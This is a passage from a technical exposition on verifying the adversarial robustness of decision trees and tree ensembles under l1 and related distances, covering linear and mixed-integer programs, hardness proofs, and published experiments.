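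Yang and colleagues state the general result behind this leaf-by-leaf search. They call a classifier (s, m)-decomposable if the input space splits into s convex polyhedra, each described by at most m linear constraints, and the label is constant on each of them. A tree with L leaves and depth D is (L, D)-decomposable, whether or not its tests are oblique. Their theorem is that a search over all s regions finds the nearest other-label point in a time of at most s times a polynomial in m and the number of features d, under l1, l2 or l∞. Within each region, a linear program finds the nearest point under l1 and l∞, and a quadratic program finds it under l2. (A classifier that copies the label of the nearest of n training points, for example, is (n, n − 1)-decomposable.)

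For a single tree, s is the number of leaves, so the total work stays modest. An oblique test may put weight on every feature, so none of the LP's variables can be dropped in advance, whereas most of them could be for a box. The proof is still small because it needs only one multiplier per test on the path, which is at most ten for a tree of depth 10, regardless of the number of features. In the 2021 experiments of Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, the l1 search over a whole oblique tree took on average about 2 milliseconds per input on breast-cancer records and about 580 milliseconds on digit images with 784 pixels. An ordinary tree on the same images took 110 milliseconds.

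A verifier with a fixed budget ε can skip many of these linear programs. If the shortfall of any test on the path, divided by that test's largest weight, exceeds ε, the leaf is out of reach and needs no LP. The same is true of every other leaf on that branch of the test. A multiplier vector found for an inner node also stays valid for every leaf below it, with zeros for the additional tests.

A tree that tests one feature at a time can also have oblique leaves in the original input space if its features are weighted sums of the inputs. For their image experiments, Yang and colleagues first reduced each picture to 25 principal components, which are weighted sums of pixels chosen to preserve most of the variation. A tree that tests one component at a time has box-shaped leaves in the space of components but oblique leaves in the space of pixels. Certifying it therefore requires linear programs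 if the budget limits pixel changes, but not if it limits component changes, and neither budget converts directly into the other.

### Features that depend on one another

Columns in tabular data are often related. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on models for such data and gives examples such as a total debt that equals mortgage debt plus credit-card debt, and a loan that may not exceed a certain percentage of income. Both relations are linear, so they can be added to the leaf's LP as constraints, even if the tree has only single-feature tests.

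Suppose an applicant has a mortgage of 0.2 and a card debt of 0.1, for a total of 0.3 in some common unit, and a stump rejects everyone whose total exceeds 0.5. The gap formula gives a distance of 0.2, but this move raises the total without changing its parts, so the record no longer adds up. If we require the total to equal the sum of its parts, the two parts must also rise by 0.2 between them, and the l1 distance is 0.4. The dual proof gives the test a multiplier of 2 and the relation a multiplier of 1 (a multiplier for an equation may have either sign). All three feature weights are then −1, and the bound is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

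Ignoring a relation is sound, because a relation only removes inputs, and removing inputs can't bring the nearest one closer. But the resulting radius may be far too small. For example, no valid record can reach a leaf that requires a total above 0.5 while both parts stay at or below 0.2. The gap formula still puts that leaf 0.2 away, whereas the solver detects that the constraints contradict each other.

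Including a relation is safe only if every record that reaches the model obeys it. If the debts are rounded to whole euros, real records will break the equation slightly, and a certificate that assumes exact equality doesn't cover them. Replacing the equation with two inequalities that let the total differ from the sum by a euro or two solves this. An LP can't exactly represent nonlinear relations, such as a ratio of debt to income, but it can instead include linear constraints that every valid record satisfies, and the result is still a lower bound.

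The distance also depends on which changes the budget counts. If the bank's software computes the total, the applicant can alter only the two parts, and it makes little sense to count the change in the total as well. The distance in the example then falls back from 0.4 to 0.2, and the gap formula can overstate it. Suppose a leaf requires a mortgage above 0.4 and a total above 0.5. Raising the mortgage by 0.2 brings both to their thresholds, so the applicant is 0.2 away, but the gaps sum to 0.4. A certificate at 0.3 would therefore be false. The remedy is to replace the total with mortgage plus card debt wherever the tree tests it, before certifying. This turns an ordinary tree into an oblique one with two features, which the LP can handle.

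### Weights, limits and units

To reflect unequal costs, a weighted version of l1 multiplies each increase in feature i by a weight ai and each decrease by a weight bi. For a leaf box, each feature can still be handled separately, and the nearest point is the same. The verifier multiplies each gap by the weight for its direction and adds the results. In the example tree from the first section, reaching leaf B requires raising x2 by 0.4, and reaching leaf D requires raising x1 by 0.2 and x2 by 0.1. If the weight is 3 for raising x1 and 1 for raising x2, the weighted distance is 0.4 to B and 0.7 to D, so B replaces D as the nearest leaf.

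For a polyhedron, the costs go into the LP's objective, which stays linear as long as no cost is negative. The check on a dual solution then requires each entry i of Aᵀλ to lie between −ai and bi.

A feature that nobody can change has an infinite cost in both directions, and one that can only grow has an infinite cost for lowering it. Cutting the leaf boxes to the permitted range, as before, has the same effect. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada show why such limits matter, using an oblique tree that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one 25-year-old machine operator, the smallest change in squared l2 distance altered his race, native country and capital losses. Once they fixed race, native country and sex, the smallest change involved his education, marital status and weekly hours.

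Fixing features can greatly increase the distance to the nearest leaf of another class. For ordinary trees on the digit images in the same experiments, the mean l1 distance to the nearest input of another class was 0.16 when every pixel could change and 13.16 when 47% of the pixels were fixed. A certificate that ignored this restriction would have been correct but almost useless, because it would have certified a much smaller distance.

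The table sums up which conditions leave the closed form intact.

| Condition | Tree with single-feature tests | Oblique tree or linked features |
|---|---|---|
| Price per feature and direction | gap times price | LP |
| Fixed, one-way or bounded feature | cut the interval, then take the gap | LP |
| Linear relation between features | LP | LP |
| Whole-number feature | round the interval inwards | MILP, or its relaxation |
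| Category | try each category | MILP, or its relaxation |

Changing the unit of a feature has the same effect as changing its weight in the l1 distance. Most researchers divide each feature by its range in the data so that it runs from 0 to 1. If incomes in the data run from 0 to 200,000 and job tenure from 0 to 40 years, a budget of 0.1 then allows a change of 20,000 in income or of 4 years in tenure, or half of each. Adding one person with an income of 2,000,000 to the data raises the allowed income change to 200,000. If the tree's thresholds are rescaled along with the inputs, it gives everyone the same label as before, but its radii differ. Two l1 radii are therefore comparable only if they come from the same scaling, and readers can't tell which changes a radius covers unless the paper also reports the scaling.

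### Prices from a spam campaign

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* derives the cost of changing each feature from what Twitter spammers have to pay for. Its detector uses 25 features of a tweet and of the chain of web addresses behind it. The researchers rated the cost of increasing and of decreasing each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. Using more hashtags costs little, though it makes an account look more suspicious. Spreading the final landing pages over more hosting servers costs a lot, because spammers need special providers who ignore complaints. The total geographical distance that a chain covers is also hard to reduce, since spammers take whatever machines they can get.

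One of their four cost schemes assigns costs of 1, 2 and 4 per unit of change to the three lower categories and rules out high-cost changes. With features scaled to run from 0 to 1, the researchers computed the exact minimum cost of changing the label and averaged it over the inputs they attacked. This takes a MILP because the detectors were boosted ensembles. Some had been trained against l∞ changes of up to 0.03 or 0.1, and others against a separate limit for each feature, with larger limits for lower-cost changes.

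| Detector | Accuracy | False positives | Mean l1 distance | Mean priced distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| l∞ limit 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.046 | 0.080 |
| l∞ limit 0.1 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.079 | 0.156 |
| Limits by cost, first version | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| Limits by cost, second version | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.049 | 0.104 |

The paper's headline figure, a 10.6-fold increase in the attacker's cost, compares the first cost-based version with ordinary training. Part of the increase may be due to model size, since the ordinary detector had 30 trees of depth up to 8 and all the others had 150 trees of depth up to 24. The comparison with l∞ training is fairer, and the gain there is a better trade-off between priced distance and false positives. The second cost-based version beats the detector with the l∞ limit of 0.03 in every column.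 The detector with the l∞ limit of 0.1 has the largest priced distance of all, but it flags 12% of harmless tweets as spam, which few operators would accept.

### Whole numbers and categories

Many features are counts. If an applicant has 3 late payments and the tree tests whether the number is at most 3.5, the gap is 0.5, but the smallest change that alters the result is one more late payment. For a box, the verifier rounds the ends of the interval inwards to whole numbers, here from 3.5 up to 4, and applies the usual formula. Rounding is not enough when a test combines several counts. Suppose the input is (0, 0) and the leaf requires 2·z1 + 2·z2 ≥ 3. The LP gives a distance of 1.5, but whole numbers that meet this condition must sum to at least 2. Finding the exact distance of 2 requires a MILP, though the LP, which is its relaxation, still gives a valid certificate for every budget below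 1.5.

A category such as type of employment has no natural order, so programmers usually one-hot encode it, replacing it with one column per possible value, of which exactly one holds a 1 and the rest hold 0. Changing the category switches one column off and another on, which adds 2 to the plain l1 distance, while moving a numerical feature across its entire scaled range adds only 1. Any l1 certificate below 2 on such data therefore covers only changes that leave every category the same, which a reader who sees a bound of 0.5 may not realise. The distance also depends on the encoding, since changing a yes-or-no feature adds 1 if it occupies one column and 2 if it occupies two. Halving the weight of one-hot columns makes these two distances equal. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada found an average l1 distance of 2.05 for ordinary trees on the census data, which is about the distance of a single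 category change.

The relaxation allows inputs that are half one category and half another. Let the columns stand for employed, self-employed and retired, with the input at (1, 0, 0), and let the leaf require the third column to be above 0.5. Three levels of care give three distances:

| What the verifier requires | Nearest point | l1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| nothing beyond the leaf box | (1, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
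| columns sum to 1 | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1 |
| columns sum to 1 and hold only 0 or 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 |

All three are sound, since each further requirement only removes points. Finding the exact answer also takes little computation in this case. No valid input has a column strictly between 0 and 1, so the verifier may replace "above 0.5" with "equal to 1" without changing the label of any valid input. The LP with the sum condition then gives 2 by itself. Kantchelian and colleagues use the same fact in their MILP. All thresholds between 0 and 1 on such a column share one variable, and one more equation makes exactly one column in the group equal to 1.

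With oblique tests the rounding trick fails, and computing the exact radius requires a MILP. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada expect this to be manageable because data with categories tend to have few features. Their census data had almost 100 one-hot columns, and an l1 search with an oblique tree took about 0.6 seconds. They warn against relaxing the problem and rounding the solution to the nearest category, since the rounded point can be far from the best one or may not even have the desired label. This is a serious defect for an explanation, but a certificate needs only the lower bound, so the verifier can solve the relaxation and skip the rounding. It can also stop a MILP solver that takes too long, because the solver maintains a proven lower bound as it searches.

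### Does an l1 ball describe a real attacker?

So far we have assumed that small l1 changes are the ones to worry about. Dyrmishi and colleagues doubt that any lp norm identifies the relevant changes well for tabular data. A small numerical change to an image leaves it looking the same. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" in a loan application alters only one entry, but it may well change the right decision, in which case a model that kept its label would be stable but wrong. This is a good reason to hold such features fixed when certifying and to consider separately how changing them affects the label.

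A second complaint is that the ball contains inputs that can't exist. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that an attack designed for images, when applied to records of network traffic, put values as high as 247,739 in a column that encodes the state of a connection as a category. A version that respected the rules of the data took little extra time. An attack needs to respect those rules because an impossible record shows nothing about the model's weakness, but including such records in the ball does a certificate no harm beyond a smaller radius. Kantchelian and colleagues defend working directly on the features on similar grounds, because it gives a guaranteed lower bound for the worst case, whatever further obstacles an attacker meets.

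The loss depends on the data, and adding the missing rules is the obvious way to recover it. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) objects that certified methods often scale poorly to tabular data with many features and mixed constraints, which limits their use in finance. This seems too pessimistic for a single tree, because a linear rule adds just one row to each leaf's LP. The problem becomes hard only with whole-number conditions that the shortcuts above can't handle. Realism is also unsettled in attack research. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 44 considered whether the altered records were feasible, but only 11 considered whether they would look plausible to an expert, and 6 whether they kept their meaning.

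The opposite mismatch, where a real attacker can easily make a change that lies outside the ball, is more damaging. A spammer can double the number of hashtags with almost no effort, and a certificate for small changes offers no protection against that, even if it is sound, because soundness covers only changes within the budget. A defender needs feature weights low enough that the weighted l1 size of any real manipulation is at most its cost to the attacker. The certified radius is then also a lower bound on the attacker's true cost of changing the prediction.

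That condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose renting a server costs 100 and lets the spammer move one feature anywhere in its range from 0 to 1. That feature's price can then be at most 100 per unit. If the same server lets the spammer move three such features at once, their prices can't add up to more than 100, because the spammer pays only once. Infinite prices are even riskier. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* uses them for changes to the hosting of landing pages, but also notes that spammers could make such changes by running fewer malicious pages or by renting cheap servers that get shut down more often. Either would reduce their profits, but only by a finite amount.

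## Sums of trees: why exact certification is hard and how a mixed-integer program does it

In a single tree, one leaf decides the label, so a verifier only needs to measure the distance to each leaf with a different label. An ensemble adds up one number from each tree, and the sign of the total, which sets the label, depends on the combination of leaves the input reaches. Three small trees show the difference. Tree 1 is the example tree from the first section, with 1 in its class 1 leaves and −1 in its class 0 leaves. Trees 2 and 3 are stumps.

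| Tree | Leaf | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.6 | −1 |
| 1 | B | x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 > 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | C | x1 > 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.3 | −1 |
| 1 | D | x1 > 0.5 and x2 > 0.3 | 1 |
| 2 | E | x1 ≤ 0.7 | −3 |
| 2 | F | x1 > 0.7 | 1 |
| 3 | G | x2 ≤ 0.3 | −1 |
| 3 | H | x2 > 0.3 | 1 |

A positive total means class 1, and a negative total means class 0. The input (0.3, 0.2) reaches leaves A, E and G, which total −5. Tree 1 alone changes its label after a move of just over 0.3 into leaf D. In the ensemble, the same move leads to D, E and H, which total −1, so the ensemble's label stays the same.

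The trees have 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations of leaves. Nine are empty (B and F, for instance, require contradictory values of x1), so seven remain to check.

| Leaves | Total | l1 distance from (0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| A, E, G | −5 | 0 |
| A, E, H | −3 | 0.1 |
| C, E, G | −5 | 0.2 |
| D, E, H | −1 | 0.3 |
| B, E, H | −1 | 0.4 |
| C, F, G | −1 | 0.4 |
| D, F, H | 3 | 0.5 |

Only the last combination has a positive total, so the radius is 0.5. Each distance is easy to compute because the intersection of overlapping leaf boxes is itself a box, so the gap formula applies. The problem is hard because T trees with L leaves each allow up to L^T combinations, which for 100 trees of depth 5 is 32^100, or about 10^150. Many will be empty, but there are too many for any verifier to check them all.

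### Leaves that are near one by one and far together

Under l∞, the distance to a combination can be computed from the distances to its leaves. If several boxes have a point in common, the gap to their intersection in each feature is the largest of the gaps to the individual boxes. The l∞ distance to the intersection is the largest of these gaps over all features, so it equals the distance to the farthest box.

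The l1 distance adds up the largest gap in each feature, and those gaps may come from different boxes. For D, F and H, the gaps in (x1, x2) are (0.2, 0.1), (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.1). The largest are 0.4 for x1 and 0.1 for x2, so the distance is 0.5. The separate l1 distances are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. Their maximum, 0.4, is too small because the changes to x1 and x2 both count toward the same budget. Their sum, 0.8, is too large because it counts the change to x1 once for D and again for F, when a single change is enough for both.

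This rules out a shortcut that works under l∞. Chen and colleagues proved that if every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, all the boxes share a point. The l∞ ball is also a box, so the result still holds when the ball is included. If a verifier finds that each leaf's box overlaps the ball and that every pair of leaf boxes overlaps, it can conclude that some input within the budget reaches all the leaves.

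Wang and colleagues point out that this fails for l1, whose ball is not a box. For example, with input (0, 0) and a budget of 1, the leaf boxes z1 ≥ 0.6 and z2 ≥ 0.6 are each 0.6 away and they overlap, but the nearest point of the overlap is (0.6, 0.6), at an l1 distance of 1.2. Under l∞ that point is only 0.6 away. Checking that each pair's overlap is within reach isn't enough either. With a third feature, a third box z3 ≥ 0.6 and a budget of 1.5, each pair's overlap is within reach at a distance of 1.2, but the overlap of all three boxes is 1.8 away.

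A verifier that used the l∞ shortcut for l1 would be sound but incomplete, since it would count some unreachable combinations as reachable. Wang and colleagues instead intersect all the boxes first and then apply the gap formula once, which takes time proportional to the number of features. This makes the check of each combination correct but does not reduce the number of combinations.

### Two proofs of hardness

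For many models, a cleverer search can avoid most combinations. But Kantchelian and colleagues proved that no method can be fast on all ensembles unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in "v1 or not v2 or v3".

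The proof turns such a list into an ensemble. Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 stands for true. Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables one after another. For "v1 or not v2 or v3", the tree first tests whether x1 is above 0.5. If so, the clause holds and the path ends in a leaf with value 1. Otherwise the tree tests x2 and, if x2 is above 0.5, x3. Only one path in each tree makes the clause false, and it ends in a leaf with value −m, where m is the number of clauses. In this example, that path has x1 low, x2 high and x3 low.

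If an input satisfies all the clauses, every tree outputs 1 and the total is m. If at least one clause fails, the total is at most (m − 1) − m = −1. So some input has a positive total exactly when all the clauses can be satisfied at once, and a fast method for finding such an input would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

This argument doesn't depend on distance, so the result holds for every norm. A small budget doesn't make certification easier. At the input with 0.5 in every feature, all variables count as false, and raising any set of features by a tiny amount makes the corresponding variables true. Any positive l1 budget therefore allows every combination of true and false values.

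If the label can change, a single altered input proves it, and anyone can check by running the model on that input. For a single tree, robustness also has a short proof, consisting of one vector of multipliers for each leaf with a different label. For ensembles, short proofs of robustness probably don't always exist, because if they did, the complexity classes NP and co-NP would be equal, which most theorists consider unlikely.

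Certification under l1 is hard even for stumps, which have one test each instead of the three in the 3-SAT trees. Wang and colleagues showed this using the knapsack problem, which asks whether some selection of items, each with a weight and a value, weighs at most C and is worth at least D. Each item becomes a feature that starts at 0 and a stump whose threshold is the item's weight. Crossing the threshold lowers the ensemble's total by the item's value. The l1 budget corresponds to the weight limit, and changing the label requires a large enough total value.

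The printed proof mishandles two boundary cases. It moves features exactly onto their thresholds, but its stumps change their output only above those thresholds. It also treats a total of 0 as negative in one place but not in another. If the weights and values are whole numbers, starting the total at D − 0.5 and setting the budget to C + 0.5 fixes both errors. A selection that weighs at most C then leaves enough budget to move each selected feature just past its threshold, and a selection worth at least D makes the total negative.

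Suppose the weights are 3, 4 and 5, the values are 4, 5 and 7, and the question is whether a selection with total weight at most 7 can have a total value of 9. The ensemble's total starts at 8.5 and the budget is 7.5. A greedy attacker would move feature 3 first, because it lowers the total most per unit of change. That uses just over 5 of the budget and leaves too little to move either of the other features, so the total stays at 1.5. Moving features 1 and 2 instead uses just over 7 and lowers the total to −0.5.

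Under an l∞ bound, each feature can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change, so an attacker doesn't have to divide a budget among them. Andriushchenko and Hein use this to certify stump ensembles exactly. They group the stumps by feature, sort the thresholds in each group, and find the worst output the group can produce when its feature changes by at most ε. The sum of these worst outputs is the worst output of the ensemble. The procedure takes O(T log T) time for T stumps.

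Stumps are also easy to certify under l0. Each changed feature counts as 1, so the best attack with K changes alters the K features with the largest possible effect, which Wang and colleagues find by sorting. The l1 case is hard because the features share a budget and changing them uses different amounts of it.

### Writing the search as a mixed-integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues used a MILP solver for the search. Their program represents an input only by which tests are true, with no variables for the feature values. This is enough because the thresholds cut each feature's range into intervals, and changing a value within its interval doesn't change the model's output.

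Each different test gets a binary variable, equal to 1 if the test is true. The three-tree ensemble has five tests, but trees 1 and 3 both ask whether x2 ≤ 0.3, so four variables suffice: p1 for x1 ≤ 0.5, p2 for x1 ≤ 0.7, q1 for x2 ≤ 0.3 and q2 for x2 ≤ 0.6. Each leaf also gets a variable, written here as the small letter of its name, which equals 1 if the input reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise. The full program for the input (0.3, 0.2) is:

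```
minimise    0.8 − 0.2·p1 − 0.2·p2 − 0.1·q1 − 0.3·q2

subject to  p1 ≤ p2,   q1 ≤ q2                     order of thresholds

            a + b + c + d = 1                      one leaf per tree
            e + f = 1
            g + h = 1

            a + b = p1                             tree 1, x1 ≤ 0.5
            a ≤ q2 ≤ 1 − b                         tree 1, x2 ≤ 0.6
            c ≤ q1 ≤ 1 − d                         tree 1, x2 ≤ 0.3
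            e = p2                                 tree 2, x1 ≤ 0.7
            g = q1                                 tree 3, x2 ≤ 0.3

            −a + b − c + d − 3e + f − g + h ≥ 0    changed label

            p1, p2, q1, q2 equal to 0 or 1
            a, b, ..., h between 0 and 1
```

The ordering constraints exclude combinations of p1 and p2 that no feature value can produce. A value that is at most 0.5 is also at most 0.7, so p1 = 1 forces p2 = 1. For a feature with K thresholds, K − 1 such inequalities are enough, one for each pair of neighbouring thresholds.

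The next two groups make the leaves agree with the tests. At the root of tree 1, the test is true exactly when the input ends in A or B, so a + b = p1. A test lower down needs a pair of inequalities instead of an equation, because the input may not reach it. If x1 is above 0.5, then a and b are both 0, and the constraint a ≤ q2 ≤ 1 − b lets q2 take either value.

Only the test variables have to be declared as integers. Once they have values, the constraints set the variable for every leaf off the input's path to 0, and the remaining one must be 1 because each tree's leaf variables sum to 1. Kantchelian and colleagues leave the leaf variables continuous so that the solver has fewer variables to branch on.

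The changed-label constraint multiplies each leaf variable by the leaf's value and requires the sum to have the opposite sign or equal 0. It therefore includes its boundary, as the closed leaf boxes do. Including the boundary is harmless for a verifier because additional admissible points can only lower the minimum.

### The l1 distance as a sum over tests

The objective has to equal the l1 distance, although the program has no variables for the feature values. The interval in which each feature ends up is enough to determine the distance, because the shortest move into an interval stops at its nearest end. For x1, which starts at 0.3, the distance is 0 up to 0.5, then 0.2 up to 0.7, and 0.4 beyond that. The expression 0.4 − 0.2·p1 − 0.2·p2 takes these three values. For x2, which starts at 0.2, the distances are 0, 0.1 and 0.4, and the expression is 0.4 − 0.1·q1 − 0.3·q2. The objective is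 the sum of the two expressions.

The same works for any number of thresholds. Let c0, c1, …, cK be the costs of a feature's K + 1 intervals from left to right, and let p1, …, pK be its test variables in the order of their thresholds. The cost is then

cK + (c0 − c1)·p1 + (c1 − c2)·p2 + … + (cK−1 − cK)·pK

If the feature ends in interval m, the tests at the first m thresholds are false and the rest are true. The remaining terms are cK + (cm − cm+1) + … + (cK−1 − cK), which sum to cm.

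Squared l2 distances, and distances with a separate weight for each feature and direction of change, fit the same formula with different coefficients. The l∞ distance does not, because it is a maximum over features rather than a sum. Kantchelian and colleagues handle it by adding one variable, requiring the change in each feature to be at most that variable, and minimising it. So l1 is simpler to write as a MILP, even though l∞ is easier for stumps.

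Their implementation handles open edges with a guard value of 10⁻⁴, about the size of the solver's own numerical tolerance, and this needs changing for l1 certificates. If the guard lengthens every move across an edge, the errors add up over the features. With 784 pixels, the computed l1 distance could be too large by 0.078, whereas the l∞ distance would be off by only 0.0001. A verifier can leave out the guard and compute the infimum.

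### How the solver reaches 0.5

For the small ensemble, the solver's division into cases is short enough to do by hand.

Suppose first that p2 = 1, which means x1 is at most 0.7. Then e = 1 and tree 2 contributes −3. The other two trees can add at most 1 each, so the total is at most −1 and the label cannot change in this case.

Now suppose p2 = 0. The ordering constraint makes p1 = 0 too, and moving x1 this far adds 0.4 to the objective. If q1 = 1, the input reaches C, F and G, and the total is −1 again. If q1 = 0, it reaches D, F and H, and the total is 3. The objective is then lowest at q2 = 1, where it is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

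This list of cases is a proof that the radius is 0.5. In larger problems, the solver settles each case with a linear program, whose multipliers give a bound that anyone can check, just as for a single leaf. A certificate for an ensemble is therefore a tree of cases with a small proof at the end of each branch. The MILP grows in proportion to the model, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

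Fixing the budget ε often shortens the search. Any threshold more than ε away from the input is out of reach, so its test keeps its present value and its variable can be removed. At ε = 0.25, the thresholds 0.7 and 0.6 are both out of reach, so tree 2 stays at −3 and the input is certified without any splitting. At ε = 0.45, each threshold is within reach and the solver has to search. It can still stop as soon as its lower bound exceeds 0.45, without finding the exact radius.

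### The digit experiment of 2016

Kantchelian and colleagues used their program to make the first exact comparison between tree ensembles and other classifiers. The task was to tell handwritten twos from sixes in MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel digit images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They trained on 11,876 images and selected 100 test images that all the models classified correctly. For each model and test image, they looked for the smallest change to the image that would change the predicted label, measured separately under l0, l1, l2 and l∞.

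| Model | Test error | How they found the smallest move |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, l1 penalty | 1.5% | exact (Gurobi) |
| Logistic regression, l2 penalty | 1.5% | exact (Gurobi) |
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees of depth 4) | 0.25% | exact (Gurobi) |
| Random forest (80 trees, depth up to 22) | 0.20% | exact (Gurobi) |
| Two sets of 30 linear classifiers | 0.20% | exact (Gurobi) |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | attack |
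| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | attack |
| Hardened boosted trees (1,000 trees of depth 6) | 0.20% | best solution after an hour |

(Gurobi is a commercial MILP solver. The penalties in the first two rows keep the models' weights small during training and have nothing to do with the norm of the attack.)

The two ordinary tree ensembles were the least robust models in every norm, although they were among the most accurate. Under l1 and l2, negligible changes to an input were enough to flip their labels. This surprised many people who had attributed the fragility of neural networks to their being nearly linear around each input, since a tree ensemble is a step function.

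The trees' last place is certain only against the linear models and the sets of linear classifiers. For the neural network and the support vector machine, the researchers had attacks but no exact method, so those figures are upper bounds on the radius, and the gap to the trees could be narrower than it looked. The researchers also tuned the models' settings on the test images, so the error rates are somewhat optimistic.

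The hardened model in the last row had trained on additional images altered to mislead it, with up to 28 pixels changed in each. After a day on a six-core machine, Gurobi had not finished solving the problem for this model and was still opening new cases. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore gave Gurobi a good attack as a starting point and reported the best attack it had found after one hour.

By that measure, the hardened model was the most robust under l0, but under l1, l2 and l∞ its label was significantly easier to change than that of the ordinary boosted trees. The l1 result is more certain than the l0 result because the figures for the hardened model are upper bounds, while those for the ordinary trees are exact. The hardened model's true l1 radii can therefore be no larger than reported, but a better attack might shrink its l0 advantage. Protecting the model in one norm had made it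 weaker in others, which the l0 results alone would not show.

### Running times since then

Solvers and computers have improved a good deal since 2016, but larger forests still take much longer to verify. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) timed the same MILP under l∞ on random forests of depth 3 to 9 with 5 to 125 trees, using SCIP, an open-source solver, on a single processor core. The time rose steeply with both depth and number of trees, either exponentially or like a high power. Forests with a tenth of the trees were between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster to verify.

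They also compared eight ways of training an ensemble on six data sets. Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds on the test sets, and on each data set the slowest method took about 100 times as long as the fastest. Boosted trees were about ten times faster to verify than most forests. The depth and number of trees differed between training methods, so the results don't show how much of the difference in speed is due to size. Two kinds of robust forest that trained quickly took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, which matters to anyone who trains and verifies many versions of a model before choosing one.

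These times don't carry over to l1. The l1 ball is smaller than the l∞ ball of the same radius, so fewer combinations are reachable, but the features now share one budget, which makes the remaining search harder. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

Wang and colleagues' 2020 l1 measurements are for very small models. On an ordinary 2.7 GHz processor, the MILP took 0.02 to 0.11 seconds per input for ensembles of 20 stumps and 0.03 to 0.10 seconds for ensembles of 20 trees. Exact l1 certification is NP-complete for both kinds of model, but we can infer little from that worst-case result about running times for ensembles this small.

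For larger models, the best l1 figures come from work on counterfactual explanations, which looks for the same smallest change. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) gives a different MILP for the problem and reports solutions within seconds, with orders of magnitude less computation than earlier exact methods. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) compares that MILP with three alternatives under l1.

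Their own method uses constraint programming, which narrows lists of possible values by logical deduction. It represents each numerical feature with one variable, the index of its interval, where the MILP uses a row of yes-or-no variables. Reaching a leaf restricts these indices to a range, and a lookup table gives the cost of each interval. When the solver rules out a leaf, it immediately removes the intervals that no longer fit and then the leaves of other trees that depended on them.

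The table shows median times per input for random forests that average the scores of 100 trees of depth 5. Gurobi 12 solved the MILP, and each run used eight processor threads.

| Data set | Features after encoding | Constraint programming | MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student performance | 43 | 1.4 s | 5.8 s |
| Seeds | 7 | 1.6 s | 20.2 s |
| Phishing | 30 | 2.1 s | 6.8 s |
| Adult (census) | 41 | 4.6 s | 10.3 s |
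| Online news | 59 | 6.3 s | 41.9 s |
| Spambase | 57 | 11.6 s | 61.9 s |

Both methods solved more than 99% of the inputs within the 900-second limit. The number of features does not predict the solving time well. The seeds data have only seven features, but all are continuous, so the trees can place many different thresholds on each, whereas most of the phishing features are binary and allow only one threshold.

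Constraint programming was faster than the MILP on all ten data sets in the study, partly because the measured times include setting up the problem. Without setup, the two methods were very close. Someone who certifies thousands of inputs for one model can build the MILP once and then change only the objective and the label constraint for each input, so constraint programming's advantage may largely disappear.

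A third method did best on forests where each tree casts one vote, but became inefficient when trees contribute numerical scores. It translates the search into logical clauses and uses a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies all the compulsory clauses at the lowest total penalty for breaking the optional ones. A fourth method, which uses a logic solver to answer a series of yes-or-no questions about the distance, was rarely competitive.

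In their search, Khouna and colleagues require the new class to win by a small positive margin, which makes sense for an explanation that should hold up. A verifier with the same requirement could miss inputs that flip the label by less than the margin, and would then overstate the radius. Their search also targets one chosen class, but with more than two classes, the radius is the smallest distance over all the other classes.

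### Ensembles with thresholds far apart

Restricting the model also avoids the hardness. In an earlier paper, Calzavara and colleagues defined large-spread ensembles, in which any two trees that test the same feature use thresholds more than 2ε apart. A change of at most ε to a feature can then cross thresholds in only one tree. An attack on the ensemble therefore splits into separate attacks on single trees, whose l1 norms add up.

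If each tree casts one vote, exact certification is now easy in every lp norm. The verifier computes each tree's radius by the single-tree method, sorts the trees by radius, and adds up the smallest radii until enough votes have changed to change the majority. No other selection of trees could do this with a smaller change to the features, because all votes count the same.

The knapsack problem reappears with boosted trees because their leaves have different values. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) showed that certifying large-spread boosted ensembles takes only linear time under l∞ but remains NP-hard under l1. The l1 result is expected, because each stump in the knapsack proof uses its own feature and so can't conflict with the others.

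However, knapsack problems are hard only when the numbers are large, and the 2024 paper uses the standard method for small numbers. The verifier keeps a table of the largest possible effect for each whole-number budget and updates it tree by tree, choosing at most one leaf from each. For the three stumps with weights 3, 4 and 5, the finished table for budgets from 0 to 7 contains 0, 0, 0, 4, 5, 7, 7 and 9. The last entry exceeds the starting total of 8.5, so the label can change.

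The running time is proportional to the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the budget in its smallest units. A budget of 1 is 1,000 units if all distances have three decimals, and a million if they have six. Rounding the distances down and the budget up keeps the table small and the verifier sound, but the verifier is no longer complete.

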